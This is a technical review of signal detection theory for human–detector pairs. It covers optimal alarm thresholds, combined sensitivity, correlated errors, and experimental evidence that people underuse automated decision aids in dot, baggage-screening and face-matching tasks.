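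With its threshold at −0.3, as in Meyer and Kuchar, the detector flags 78.8% of signals and 42.1% of noise cases. The person's threshold becomes −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence. After an alarm, the person says "signal" in 96.6% of signal cases and 79.4% of noise cases. After silence, the person says "signal" in 57.4% of signal cases and 20.8% of noise cases. The combined hit rate is 0.788 × 0.966 + 0.212 × 0.574 = 88.3%, and the same calculation for noise cases gives a false-alarm rate of 45.5%.

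| Arrangement | Detector's threshold | Person's threshold after alarm / silence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | −0.69 | (none) | 88.4% | 57.7% | 0.405 |
| Pair, detector at its own optimum | −0.69 | −1.12 / 0.60 | 89.1% | 48.0% | 0.349 |
| Pair, detector at −0.3 | −0.30 | −1.32 / 0.31 | 88.3% | 45.5% | 0.345 |

Nearly all of the pair's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. The best detector threshold for the pair is about −0.28, whereas the best for the detector alone is −0.69. Sorkin and Woods also found that the two thresholds differ. Using −0.69 for the pair raises the cost by only 0.004 per case, while working together lowers it by 0.06. The increase is small because an ideal person knows where the threshold is and corrects for most of the error. A threshold of 0 would also be acceptable, with a cost of 0.347.

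Letting the person set two thresholds is better than combining two separate verdicts by a fixed rule. If the detector and the person each decided alone, with the same threshold, and the organisation acted whenever either verdict was "signal", the lowest possible cost would be 0.355. According to Meyer and Kuchar, Papastavrou and Athans had already concluded more generally that passing one verdict on to the next decision-maker is never worse than merging verdicts at the end, provided everyone makes optimal use of the information they have.

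### Where the detector's threshold should go

For the detector alone, an alarm was an action. For the pair, an alarm only makes the person more likely to act. In a signal case it raises the probability of action from H_silence to H_alarm, and in a noise case from F_silence to F_alarm. The argument that gave β* for the detector alone works again if we multiply the benefit and the harm of an alarm by these differences. The detector should alarm when the likelihood ratio of its evidence is above

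β_A = β* × (F_alarm − F_silence)/(H_alarm − H_silence)

Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, proved an equivalent result for two decision-makers in sequence. The fraction on the right is generally not 1, so the first decision-maker's best threshold generally differs from the one it would use alone. With normal curves, the two coincide only when β* = 1, because the noise and signal sides of the problem are then mirror images. In Seo and colleagues' example, 70% of cases are signals and both errors cost the same. The best pair of settings gave an average cost of 0.2186, against 0.2214 when both decision-makers worked from the true base rate. (Their second decision-maker wrongly assumes that the first uses the same threshold as they would, so part of the adjustment makes up for that misunderstanding.)

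With an ideal person, we have to apply the formula repeatedly because the detector's threshold and the person's thresholds depend on each other. We can start with any detector threshold, calculate the person's two thresholds, put the resulting rates into the formula to get a new detector threshold, and repeat until nothing changes.

Both examples so far had common signals. Rare signals make the difference larger and reverse its direction. Suppose that the detector and the person each have a d′ of 2, that 1% of cases are signals, and that a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms. Then β* = 9.9, and the detector alone should use a strict threshold of 1.15. For 10,000 cases, in units of one false alarm, the results are these:

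| Arrangement | Detector's threshold | Detector's alarms | Final hits (of 100) | Final false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 1.15 | 202 | 44 | 158 | 716 |
| Pair, detector at its own optimum | 1.15 | 202 | 60 | 123 | 524 |
| Pair, detector at the pair's optimum | 0.47 | 771 | 66 | 142 | 480 |

The detector should alarm almost four times as often when an ideal person will check its alarms, because its false alarms then do little harm but its misses are still harmful. At the best threshold for the pair, an alarm in a noise case raises the probability of a needless action from 0.3% to only 16%, since the person rejects most false alarms. An alarm in a signal case raises the probability of the right action from 24% to 84%.

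Leaving the detector at its own optimum now costs 9% more than necessary, although the pair still gets about four-fifths of the available saving. Sorkin and Woods wrote of "large gains in system performance" from adjusting the monitor, but they were thinking of adjustments that account for the operator's workload, which is not a problem for an ideal person. In the table above, the person examines all 10,000 cases anyway, so the extra 569 alarms add no cost. If each alarm interrupted the person at a cost of more than about 8% of a final false alarm, lowering the threshold from 1.15 to 0.47 would cost more than it saved.

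A detector that is useless alone can still be valuable to a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector's marginal value as how much its output can reduce expected loss beyond what the person can achieve with their own information. The paper shows that this can be much smaller or much larger than the detector's value by itself, and one of its illustrations is a very rare disease. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and that treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 33%. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by ten, and so does a suspicious finding at the bedside. Either one alone raises the probability to only 9%, so the detector would have no value if evaluated by itself. Both together raise it to 50%, which is enough to justify treatment.

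### How good can the pair be?

Expected cost depends on both how well the pair tells signal from noise and where its thresholds are set. Combined sensitivity, d′eff, separates the two. It is the d′ we get by treating the final hit and false-alarm rates as if they came from a single detector. In the example with equal partners and the detector's threshold at −0.3, d′eff is 1.30.

The absolute ceiling applies when the detector passes on its full evidence and not just an alarm. If the errors are independent, that ceiling is

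d′eff = √(d′_H² + d′_A²)

O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, explain this with Pythagoras' theorem. If the detector's evidence is plotted on one axis and the person's on a perpendicular axis, the average noise case and the average signal case are d′_A apart along the first axis and d′_H apart along the second. The combined sensitivity is the straight-line distance between these two points. In their experiment, four independent gauges with a d′ of 0.649 each had a combined d′ of √4 × 0.649 = 1.298.

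A yes/no alarm discards some of this. Evidence just above the detector's threshold produces the same alarm as overwhelming evidence, and the person cannot tell which it was. To find out how much is lost, Meyer and Kuchar took many combinations of d′_H and d′_A and varied the detector's threshold for each, with the person always responding ideally, until d′eff was as high as it could go. They then fitted a formula to the results:

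d′eff ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 × d′_H × d′_A)

| Person's d′ | Detector's d′ | Better one alone | Ideal pair, yes/no alarm | Formula | Ideal pair, full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

The formula accounts for 99.7% of the variation in their results, but it has two flaws. When one partner's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's, it puts the ideal pair below its better member, which is impossible because an ideal person can always ignore a poor detector or obey a very good one. It also treats the two partners as interchangeable. The pair reaches a d′ of about 2.16 when the person's d′ is 2 and the detector's is 1, but 2.06 when those values are swapped, because less information is lost when the weaker partner's evidence is reduced to a yes or no.

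The loss from using a yes/no alarm is moderate in money terms. In the example with equal partners, sharing the full evidence would lower the cost from 0.345 to 0.323, so the yes/no alarm provides almost three-quarters of the possible saving.

The pair gains most over its better member when the two are about equally good. If the person sees the detector's full evidence, the pair's d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared d′s. Adding a partner half as sensitive therefore raises d′ by 12%, while adding an equal partner raises it by 41%. The same pattern holds with a yes/no alarm. Suppose base rates and costs are equal, the person has a d′ of 1 and the detector has a d′ of 2. An alarm then lowers the person's threshold so far that their own evidence seldom outweighs it. They correctly overrule 12% of the detector's false alarms and wrongly overrule 1.5% of its true ones. Because true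 alarms are much more common than false ones, the error rate falls only from 15.9% for the detector alone to 15.2% for the pair. When both have a d′ of 1, it falls from 30.9% for either alone to 25.8% for the pair.

So adding a human check to a far better detector, or a mediocre detector to a skilled human, should improve detection only slightly, even if everything goes well.

### Giving the detector too much or too little weight

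A person may not give the detector the ideal weight. Meyer and Kuchar measured this weight as the gap between ln β_silence and ln β_alarm, divided by the ideal gap. A value of 0 means that the person ignores the detector, 1 is ideal, and at very high values the person obeys the detector regardless of their own evidence. The table uses their method to show the combined sensitivity of three pairs, with equal base rates and costs and the detector's threshold at the midpoint.

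| Weight given to the detector | Person 2, detector 1 | Both 1 | Person 1, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the ideal | 2.12 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| Ideal | 2.16 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Twice the ideal | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Three times the ideal | 1.76 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Always obeys | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A skilled person with a weak detector loses little by ignoring it, but does worse than they would unaided if they give it three times its proper weight. When the detector is much better than the person, giving it half its proper weight lowers the pair's performance to 1.86, which is worse than the detector alone. When the two are equally good, every weight in the middle column leaves the pair at least as good as either one alone.

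The possible gain from an unequal pair is therefore small, and the possible loss is large. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that pairing a person and a detector of very different abilities has little benefit, and that designers who do so anyway should take particular care that people trust the detector neither too much nor too little.

### When the detector and the person share evidence

All these ceilings assume that the detector and the person make independent errors. This means that among signal cases alone, and among noise cases alone, a misleading reading by one is no more likely when the other has one too. If both are good, they will still agree most of the time, because both will usually be right.

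That is often false. A tumour that is faint on the X-ray is hard for both the program and the radiologist to detect. Both may also be relying on the same image, laboratory results or textbooks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of human forecasters and language models were positively correlated, both on a benchmark of forecasting questions and on 43 social science experiments. Meyer and Kuchar therefore say that their estimates of the benefit are probably too high.

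The thesis by Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, sets out a formula by Sorkin and Dai for the best possible performance of a group whose members' errors are correlated. For two members who share their full evidence, with a correlation of r between their errors, it reduces to

d′eff = √[(d′_H² + d′_A² − 2r × d′_H × d′_A)/(1 − r²)]

When r = 0, this is the Pythagorean ceiling. For two partners with a d′ of 1, the ceiling falls from 1.41 to 1.26 at a correlation of 0.25, to 1.15 at 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.8. Hays gives the extreme case of two aircraft engine gauges that always show the same reading, which together are worth no more than one gauge. Hays also tested the idea on students who judged from nine gauges on a screen whether a signal was present. In some trials, group members saw partly the same values, with a correlation of 0.25. As the formula predicts,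 larger groups did better, but overlapping information reduced a group's performance.

When the detector and the person differ in sensitivity, the weaker one adds nothing if their correlation, r, equals the ratio of the lower sensitivity to the higher. A detector half as sensitive as the person therefore adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. Above that point, combined sensitivity rises again in the formula, because the weaker source carries mostly the same noise as the stronger one and an ideal person could use it to estimate that noise and subtract it. This is correct in theory but of doubtful use in practice. The person would have to count a high reading from the detector as evidence against a signal, and a hospital seems unlikely to train its staff to do that.

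Shared evidence does more harm if the person doesn't allow for it. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect: the person treats the detector's advice as a separate piece of evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. A physician may see a worrying blood test, then receive an alert that was itself based on the blood test, and count the test twice. A person who weights two sources as if they were independent has a combined sensitivity of

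d′eff = (d′_H² + d′_A²)/√(d′_H² + d′_A² + 2r × d′_H × d′_A)

A person who ignores the correlation between their own evidence and the detector's can do worse than they would alone. With a d′ of 2 for the person, 1 for the detector and a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is only 1.89. When the detector's d′ is half the person's, the combination is worse than the person alone once the correlation exceeds 0.31. When the two have equal d′, ignoring the correlation doesn't reduce the combined d′, because equal weights are right at any correlation. But the person is still overconfident in the combined evidence and so puts the threshold in the wrong place. If β* is 9.9 and the correlation is 0.5, they will act once the likelihood ratio of the combined evidence reaches 4.6.

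A yes/no alarm doesn't prevent this. If the equal partners have a β* of 0.5 and the detector's evidence is identical to the person's, the alarm adds no information, and the person should keep the threshold of −0.69. If they instead use the thresholds for independent evidence, −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence, they will always agree with the detector, because their evidence is above −0.3 after an alarm and below −0.3 after silence. The effective threshold is then −0.3, and the cost rises from 0.405 without the detector to 0.422 with it. If the detector had been set at its own optimum of −0.69, the same mistake would not have raised the cost. The best setting for an ideal pair is therefore riskier than the detector's own best setting if nobody is sure that the errors are independent.

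In the model of Amin and colleagues, a detector makes a person's decisions worse exactly when the loss from misusing its advice exceeds the advice's marginal value. The effect of improving the detector depends on overlap, the share of the detector's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With low overlap, a weak detector helps even a person who double-counts the shared information. With intermediate overlap, the person is better off without the detector until it becomes good enough. With high overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the decision should pass directly from the person alone to the detector alone as the detector improves. At every level of overlap, a sufficiently good detector should decide alone, as long as people do not get better at using it. This conclusion depends heavily on that last condition, because a person who combined the evidence ideally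 would never make the detector's decisions worse.

How much independent information people still have differs by task and has to be measured. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of unaided people with an AI model on 3,957 items from eight datasets in safety-related fields. The model was right on 65.3% of the items. The people were right on a further 12.7%, which is more than a third of the items the model got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have scored 78.0%. This ceiling was higher for a model paired with people than for two models paired together. It is more optimistic than d′eff, because even an ideal person does not know which partner is right in a given case. The methods tested in the study did not consistently achieve any of the gain.

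### The remaining assumptions

Meyer and Kuchar list further conditions for their analysis, and each failure moves the answer in a direction that one can work out.

This analysis assumes that the person and the organisation have the same costs, and that these costs do not depend on whether there was an alarm. In many workplaces, missing something after an alarm looks far worse than missing it after silence. If blame doubles the person's cost of a miss after an alarm, their threshold in the example with equal partners falls from −1.32 to −2.01. They will then act on alarms that the organisation would want them to reject.

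They also assume that events are independent over time. The sepsis program recalculates its score every 15 minutes from a mostly unchanged record, so four alerts in an hour are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A clinician who adjusts the threshold again after each one double-counts the evidence, like the physician with the blood test.

Another condition is that an alarm shifts only the person's threshold, not their sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that suggests otherwise. People seemed to be on one ROC curve after an alarm and on a different one after silence, perhaps because an alarm makes them look more carefully. This would change the best threshold for the detector. Suppose, in the example with equal partners, that the person's d′ doubles to 2 after an alarm and that looking carefully takes no effort. The detector's best threshold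 then drops from about −0.3 to about −1.8, where it flags nine in ten of the noise cases and its alarms serve mainly to make the person pay attention. No one could look that carefully all day, so any calculation that counts on extra attention has to include the effort it takes.

Effort can also count in a detector's favour. Meyer and Kuchar note that even a rather insensitive aid may be worth having if it is easier to use than other sources of information, or if it helps an experienced operator keep track of what a system is doing. Neither benefit appears in d′eff. They think that whoever proposes such a detector should specify the benefit clearly, and that an organisation should think carefully before adding a detector that neither improves detection nor has another demonstrable use.

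## How far people fall short of the ideal use of a detector

People using a detector usually move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as the detector's quality justifies. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Because of it, the theoretical ceiling for an ideal pair of person and detector overestimates how well a real pair will perform. A forecast used to decide whether a detector is worth buying needs to allow for how people will use it.

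### Thresholds that move too little

People shift their threshold too little even without a detector. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two briefly flashed squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, or that a correct answer on that side would earn three points instead of one. With either cue, the ideal threshold is at a likelihood ratio of 3. People shifted in the right direction in every condition, but by less than the ideal amount, and they shifted less for points than for probabilities. Their d′ also fell when they had to use a shifted threshold, which suggests that such a threshold is hard to hold steady.

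People fall further short of the ideal as the evidence gets weaker. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found this in people with and without autism, who had to allow for unequal base rates while judging images of varying contrast. The task is harder with weak evidence because the threshold has to move further for the same change in β.

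People keep relying on poor evidence even when they get feedback or have money at stake. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or no memory to go on and could have avoided the most serious errors by following a simple rule. They still made at least 25% of these errors on average, even when a message scolded them after each one. The results were similar when their own money was at stake. In the last experiment there was nothing to remember, yet most people still relied partly on information they knew was useless.

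According to Meyer and Kuchar, people who work with detectors tend to adjust too little to informative alarms and give too much weight to worthless ones. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 gets alarms that are no better than chance, and moves their threshold by 0.6 in whichever direction the alarm suggests. Their d′ will fall to 1.69. If they move the threshold by only 0.2, their d′ will fall to 1.96, so giving worthless alarms a little weight does almost no harm.

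### Seven models of a pair

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared the performance of real pairs, each made up of a person and a detector, with seven models of how a person might use a detector. Each model predicts the pair's performance from how well the person and the detector each do alone. H_H and F_H are the person's unaided hit and false-alarm rates, H_A and F_A are the detector's, and R is the share of cases the detector gets right.

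| Model | How the pair decides | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | The person sees the detector's full evidence and weights each source by its d′ | d′eff = √(d′_H² + d′_A²) |
| Uniform weighting | The same, but with equal weights | d′eff = (d′_H + d′_A)/√2 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person sees only a yes or no, and sets the two ideal thresholds | Formulas in the previous section |
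| Either flags | The answer is "signal" if either of them says so | H = 1 − (1 − H_H)(1 − H_A), and likewise for F |
| Better member decides | The person obeys a better detector and ignores a worse one | d′eff = the larger of d′_H and d′_A |
| Probability matching | When they disagree, the person follows the detector with probability R | H = R × H_A + (1 − R) × H_H, and likewise for F |
| Coin flip | When they disagree, the person follows the detector half the time | H = ½(H_H + H_A), and likewise for F |

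Probability matching is named after a habit in guessing games. If a light is red 70% of the time, many people guess red on about 70% of turns, although guessing red every time would win more often. The formulas for probability matching and the coin flip hold even if the person and the detector tend to make the same mistakes.

For a worked prediction, take the average unaided participant in the paper's first experiment, with a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. That is a d′ of 2.00. The detector has a d′ of 3 and its threshold at the midpoint, so its rates are 93.3% and 6.7%, and R is 0.93. Under probability matching,

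H = 0.93 × 0.933 + 0.07 × 0.82 = 0.925

F = 0.93 × 0.067 + 0.07 × 0.14 = 0.072

and the combined d′ is 1.44 + 1.46 = 2.90. The other models give these results, if half of the cases are signals:

| Model | Combined d′ | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.60 | 3.6% |
| Uniform weighting | 3.53 | 3.9% |
| Optimal contingent criterion | 3.26 | 5.1% |
| Either flags | 3.11 | 10.5% |
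| Better member decides | 3.00 | 6.7% |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 7.3% |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 11.3% |
| Actual participants with the detector | 2.56 | 10% |

The either-flags rule has a respectable d′ but makes many errors because it acts like a very lenient threshold, with false alarms in 20% of noise cases. The actual participants had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% with the detector, so 10% of their decisions were wrong, compared with 16% when they worked alone. If they had copied the detector's answer every time, only 6.7% would have been wrong.

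### The dot experiments

Participants in these experiments imagined they were geologists sorting a speckled mineral into a blue and an orange strain. Each picture was a square of random pixels, with an average of 52% in the dominant colour. The researchers told participants that the detector tested the mineral's chemistry and was right 93% of the time. Its evidence was in fact a random number from one of two bell curves three standard deviations apart, so its errors were independent of the participants'. After practice, each participant judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with the detector, whose verdict appeared before the picture. After each answer, they learned whether it was right.

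The first experiment had 40 recruits and showed the verdict with a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14". The second had 37 and showed the verdict alone. The third had 36 and showed the rating again, and participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error. The researchers excluded four people from the first experiment and one from the second because their unaided d′ was below 0.5.

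The last three columns show how far each model's prediction was above the participants' actual d′. A negative number means the prediction was below it. These figures differ somewhat from those in the worked example because the researchers made a separate prediction for each person.

| Experiment | Gain in d′ from the detector | Optimal contingent criterion | Probability matching | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
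| 1 (rating) | 0.48 | +0.75 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| 2 (verdict only) | 0.55 | +0.65 | +0.08 | −0.28 |
| 3 (rating and points) | 0.58 | +0.66 | +0.08 | −0.31 |
| All three | 0.54 | +0.69 | +0.11 | −0.27 |

The detector helped people in all three experiments, but they gained less than half of what an ideal person would have gained from its yes-or-no answer alone. Probability matching came closest to predicting their performance. With the data combined, it still predicted slightly better performance than people achieved, and the 95% interval for the error was −0.01 to 0.22.

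People who saw the strength rating did no better than people who didn't, although even the crude method of weighting both sources equally would have raised their d′ by about 0.9. The points made no clear difference either.

### What were people doing?

Probability matching predicts the participants' d′ fairly well, but it is probably not how they decided. Someone using it would accept the detector's verdict in 93% of disagreements, and so would say "orange" far more readily after the verdict "orange" than after "blue". The participants' answers shifted with the verdict much less than this. None of the seven models matched both their d′ and the size of the shift.

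Bartlett and McCarley then fitted models that let people fall short of the ideal by any amount. In the contingent-criterion model, the average threshold was −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, where the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. So people moved their thresholds about half as far as they should have. A rival model, in which each person defers to the detector in some fixed share of disagreements however sure they are, fitted equally well, but only if these shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across people. The researchers thought it unlikely that people had no common tendency, and tentatively preferred the contingent-criterion model.

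A half-sized shift explains only part of the loss. In the worked example, a person who moved both thresholds exactly half the ideal distance would have a d′ of 2.95 and make 7.0% wrong decisions. The actual participants had a d′ of 2.56 and made 10% wrong decisions. Some of that difference must come from people who hardly moved their thresholds, since they lose more than the people who moved them further gain. Some may come from unsteady thresholds, as the fall in d′ in Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests.

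Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found evidence that people sometimes shift their threshold too little and at other times simply accept the detector's verdict. Their participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, in an easier or a harder version of the task, and a model that mixed these two strategies fitted best. If people do use both, training them to make bigger shifts would address only part of the problem.

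### Better detectors and harder tasks

People fall further short of the ideal with good detectors than with bad ones. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people detectors that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better detectors improved performance and the 60% detector did not. But people were close to the ideal with the 60% detector, and fell far short of it with the most reliable ones.

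*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) explains that this does not show skill with bad detectors, because the ideal response to a nearly useless detector is to give it almost no weight. The table shows the effect for a person with a d′ of 2 when base rates and costs are equal.

| Detector is right | d′ of the ideal pair | d′ lost by ignoring the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.04 | 0.04 |
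| 85% | 2.64 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 3.66 | 1.66 |

A person who underuses every detector to the same degree will therefore look sensible with the first and wasteful with the last.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the detector, with 127 participants divided among the combinations. The participants always fell short of the ideal, and the shortfall was largest when the detector was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper concludes that people fail to rely more on the detector when it improves or when their own task gets harder.

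The formula c = ln β/d′ shows how large this effect could be. After an alarm from the 93% detector, the threshold should be about −1.3 for a person with a d′ of 2 and about −2.6 for a person with a d′ of 1. If both move their thresholds by only 0.6 in each direction, the more sensitive person's combined d′ will be about 0.4 below the ideal. The less sensitive person, the kind a detector is usually supposed to help, will be about 1.0 below.

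### Baggage and faces

Judging coloured pixels is not much like the work of a screener or a border officer, so the results may not carry over. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with the help of a 93% reliable detector. The three experiments varied when the detector's verdict appeared, how predictable the knife's appearance was, and how common knives were. People used the detector about equally well in all three, but less well than in the dot task. The coin-flip model, the least efficient of those tested, came closest to their performance.

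Carragher and Hancock (2022) found much the same result with faces in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. They ran five online experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged 84 pairs alone, and some then judged 84 more with a computer's answer shown on the screen. The simulation was based on a real face-recognition program that had made no errors on these pictures, so in most of the experiments the researchers showed wrong answers for the pairs on which the program's confidence had been lowest.

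The coin-flip model predicts that if people follow the detector in half of all disagreements, the pair's accuracy will be the average of the person's accuracy and the detector's. The fourth column shows this average, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Detector | Detector alone | Person alone | Coin-flip prediction | Person with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 86.5% | 83.5% |
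| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but users not told how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Errs on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Errs on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 64.4% | 73.6% |
| Poor, but users not told how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

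The prediction is within three percentage points for each of the six good detectors. It fails completely for the poor ones, because people mostly, and rightly, disregarded them. They did this even when the researchers had told them only that the computer would be right on "most" trials, so they must have noticed its mistakes. This is more encouraging than Meyer and Kuchar's account of worthless alarms would suggest. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) later compared the same data with the formal models in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, and also found that the least efficient models came closest to people's performance.

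In the first row, the participants knew that the computer was right 97.6% of the time, but they overruled it often enough to make about seven times as many errors as it did. The fifth row may be more worrying for anyone who wants a person to catch a machine's obvious errors. The computer's errors in that row were all on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly alone. The wrong answers made people less accurate even on these easy pairs, and the participants' average d′ was 2.27, against 2.62 for the computer alone. Carragher and Hancock had expected the participants to correct the errors and so beat the computer.

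This experiment also suggests that people shift a threshold rather than give way in a fixed share of disagreements. The detector's wrong answers did more damage on hard pairs than on easy ones, so people evidently gave way more often when they were unsure. If they had given way at a fixed rate, wrong answers would have done more damage on the easy pairs, which they would otherwise have got right.

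To estimate how accurate a person will be with a good detector's help, a planner can start with the average of the person's and the detector's accuracies, and treat probability matching as the optimistic case. If the detector is much worse than the person, the person's unaided accuracy is a better guess.

### Why do people use so little of the detector?

Distrust of machines is one possible explanation for this shortfall, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with a detector were much less efficient than pairs of people working together, which fits this explanation. But people who knew that the face-recognition system was 92.9% accurate did not use it significantly better than people who had heard only that it was usually right. Distrust of machines also can't explain why people adjust too little when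 they are simply told that one of two possibilities is three times as likely as the other.

A person who overestimates their own d′ will calculate too small a shift, so overconfidence could help explain the shortfall. Carragher and Hancock note that people have only moderate insight into how well they recognise faces. But for overconfidence alone to halve the shift, a person with a d′ of 2 would have to believe it was 4, and expect to be right 98% of the time instead of 84%. That belief would be hard to maintain in the dot task, where an error message followed every mistake. Overconfidence may matter more in work without such feedback, and a later section discusses evidence on this from fact-checking.

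Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants in the dot task may have ignored the strength ratings to save effort. This is plausible, since reading and remembering a number on every trial is tiresome, but saving effort is a poor explanation for the rest of the shortfall. Copying the detector without looking at the picture would have taken the least effort, and anyone who did that would have beaten the average participant.

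Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested whether people fall short because they have a poor sense of what probabilities mean. They expressed the detector's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description, or words with a visual scale, and performance was similar with all of them. A better display might still help in some other task, but people did no better here even with the likelihood ratio, which is the number the theory requires.

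The best explanation seems to come from the memory experiments, where people would not set aside whatever evidence was in front of them. A person looking at a picture forms an impression of it and finds it hard to let a line of text outweigh that impression. The same reluctance could explain why people sometimes heed worthless alarms, since an alarm is also a kind of evidence. None of these studies tested this explanation directly against the others, and several causes may contribute. Still, the studies give little reason to expect that announcing a detector's accuracy or redesigning its read-out will be enough to make people use it ideally.

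### How far can we trust short laboratory tasks?

Nearly all of these participants were students or online volunteers with an hour or less of experience. They earned $10 for about 45 minutes in the dot experiments and £2.50 in the face experiments. The instructions may also have encouraged them to overrule the detector. In the dot task, participants were told that they could disagree with it at any time and should use their own best judgement. In the face task, they were told to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong. A bank or border agency could give its staff different instructions.

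Practice probably helps people use a detector better. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 people tracked a moving target while also looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. Over the four quarters of the experiment, they became more willing to act on its alarms and not to act when it was silent, and their scores rose. Someone who has worked with the same detector for a year may therefore do considerably better than these experiments suggest.

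Professionals are not always better than untrained people at the underlying task. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers ranging from 57% to 95% correct. With a 93% accurate detector, the officer at the bottom of that range should almost always agree with it, while the officer at the top should often rely on their own judgment, so a single instruction to the whole office would be wrong for one of them.

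## How false alarms and misses change the person's behaviour

In most of the experiments described so far, the detector kept one threshold and researchers measured how well people used it. Moving the threshold changes the mix of false alarms and misses, and people respond to that change. They may act on more or fewer alarms, act faster or slower, and look more or less carefully when there is no alarm. A person's behaviour at one threshold therefore does not reliably predict their behaviour at another.

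Even an ideal person would change how much evidence they require when the detector's threshold changes. In the worked example where the detector decides alone, it has a d′ of 3 and its best threshold is 0.23 above the midpoint. After an alarm at that setting, an ideal person would act on evidence 1/21 as strong as they would need without the detector. After silence, they would need evidence 9.4 times as strong. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.9 above the midpoint, these factors become 1/89 and 3.6, because a stricter detector's alarms deserve more weight and its silence deserves less.

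### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the detector alarms, from reliance, which means refraining from action when it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on the predictive value of an alarm, and reliance should depend on the predictive value of silence, which is the probability that a case without an alarm is noise. The resulting hypothesis is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

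When signals are rare, moving the threshold changes the predictive value of an alarm much more than that of silence. In the worked example, where 1% of cases are signals, raising the threshold from 0.23 to 0.9 increases the predictive value of an alarm from 18% to 47% but lowers that of silence only from 99.9% to 99.7%. If the hypothesis is right, the stricter setting should make people much more willing to act on alarms and only slightly less willing to trust silence, even though the detector misses nearly three times as many signals.

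### Ignored alarms

Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people respond slowly or not at all because so many earlier alarms were false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, studied it by interrupting people with warnings during a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when the predictive value (the share of warnings that were true) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most responses were fast when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest value tested.

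Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the payoffs. People put off responding to doubtful warnings because doing so earned them the most, so training would not have removed the delay.

Other people act on some alarms and ignore the rest. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is another case of probability matching. About 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

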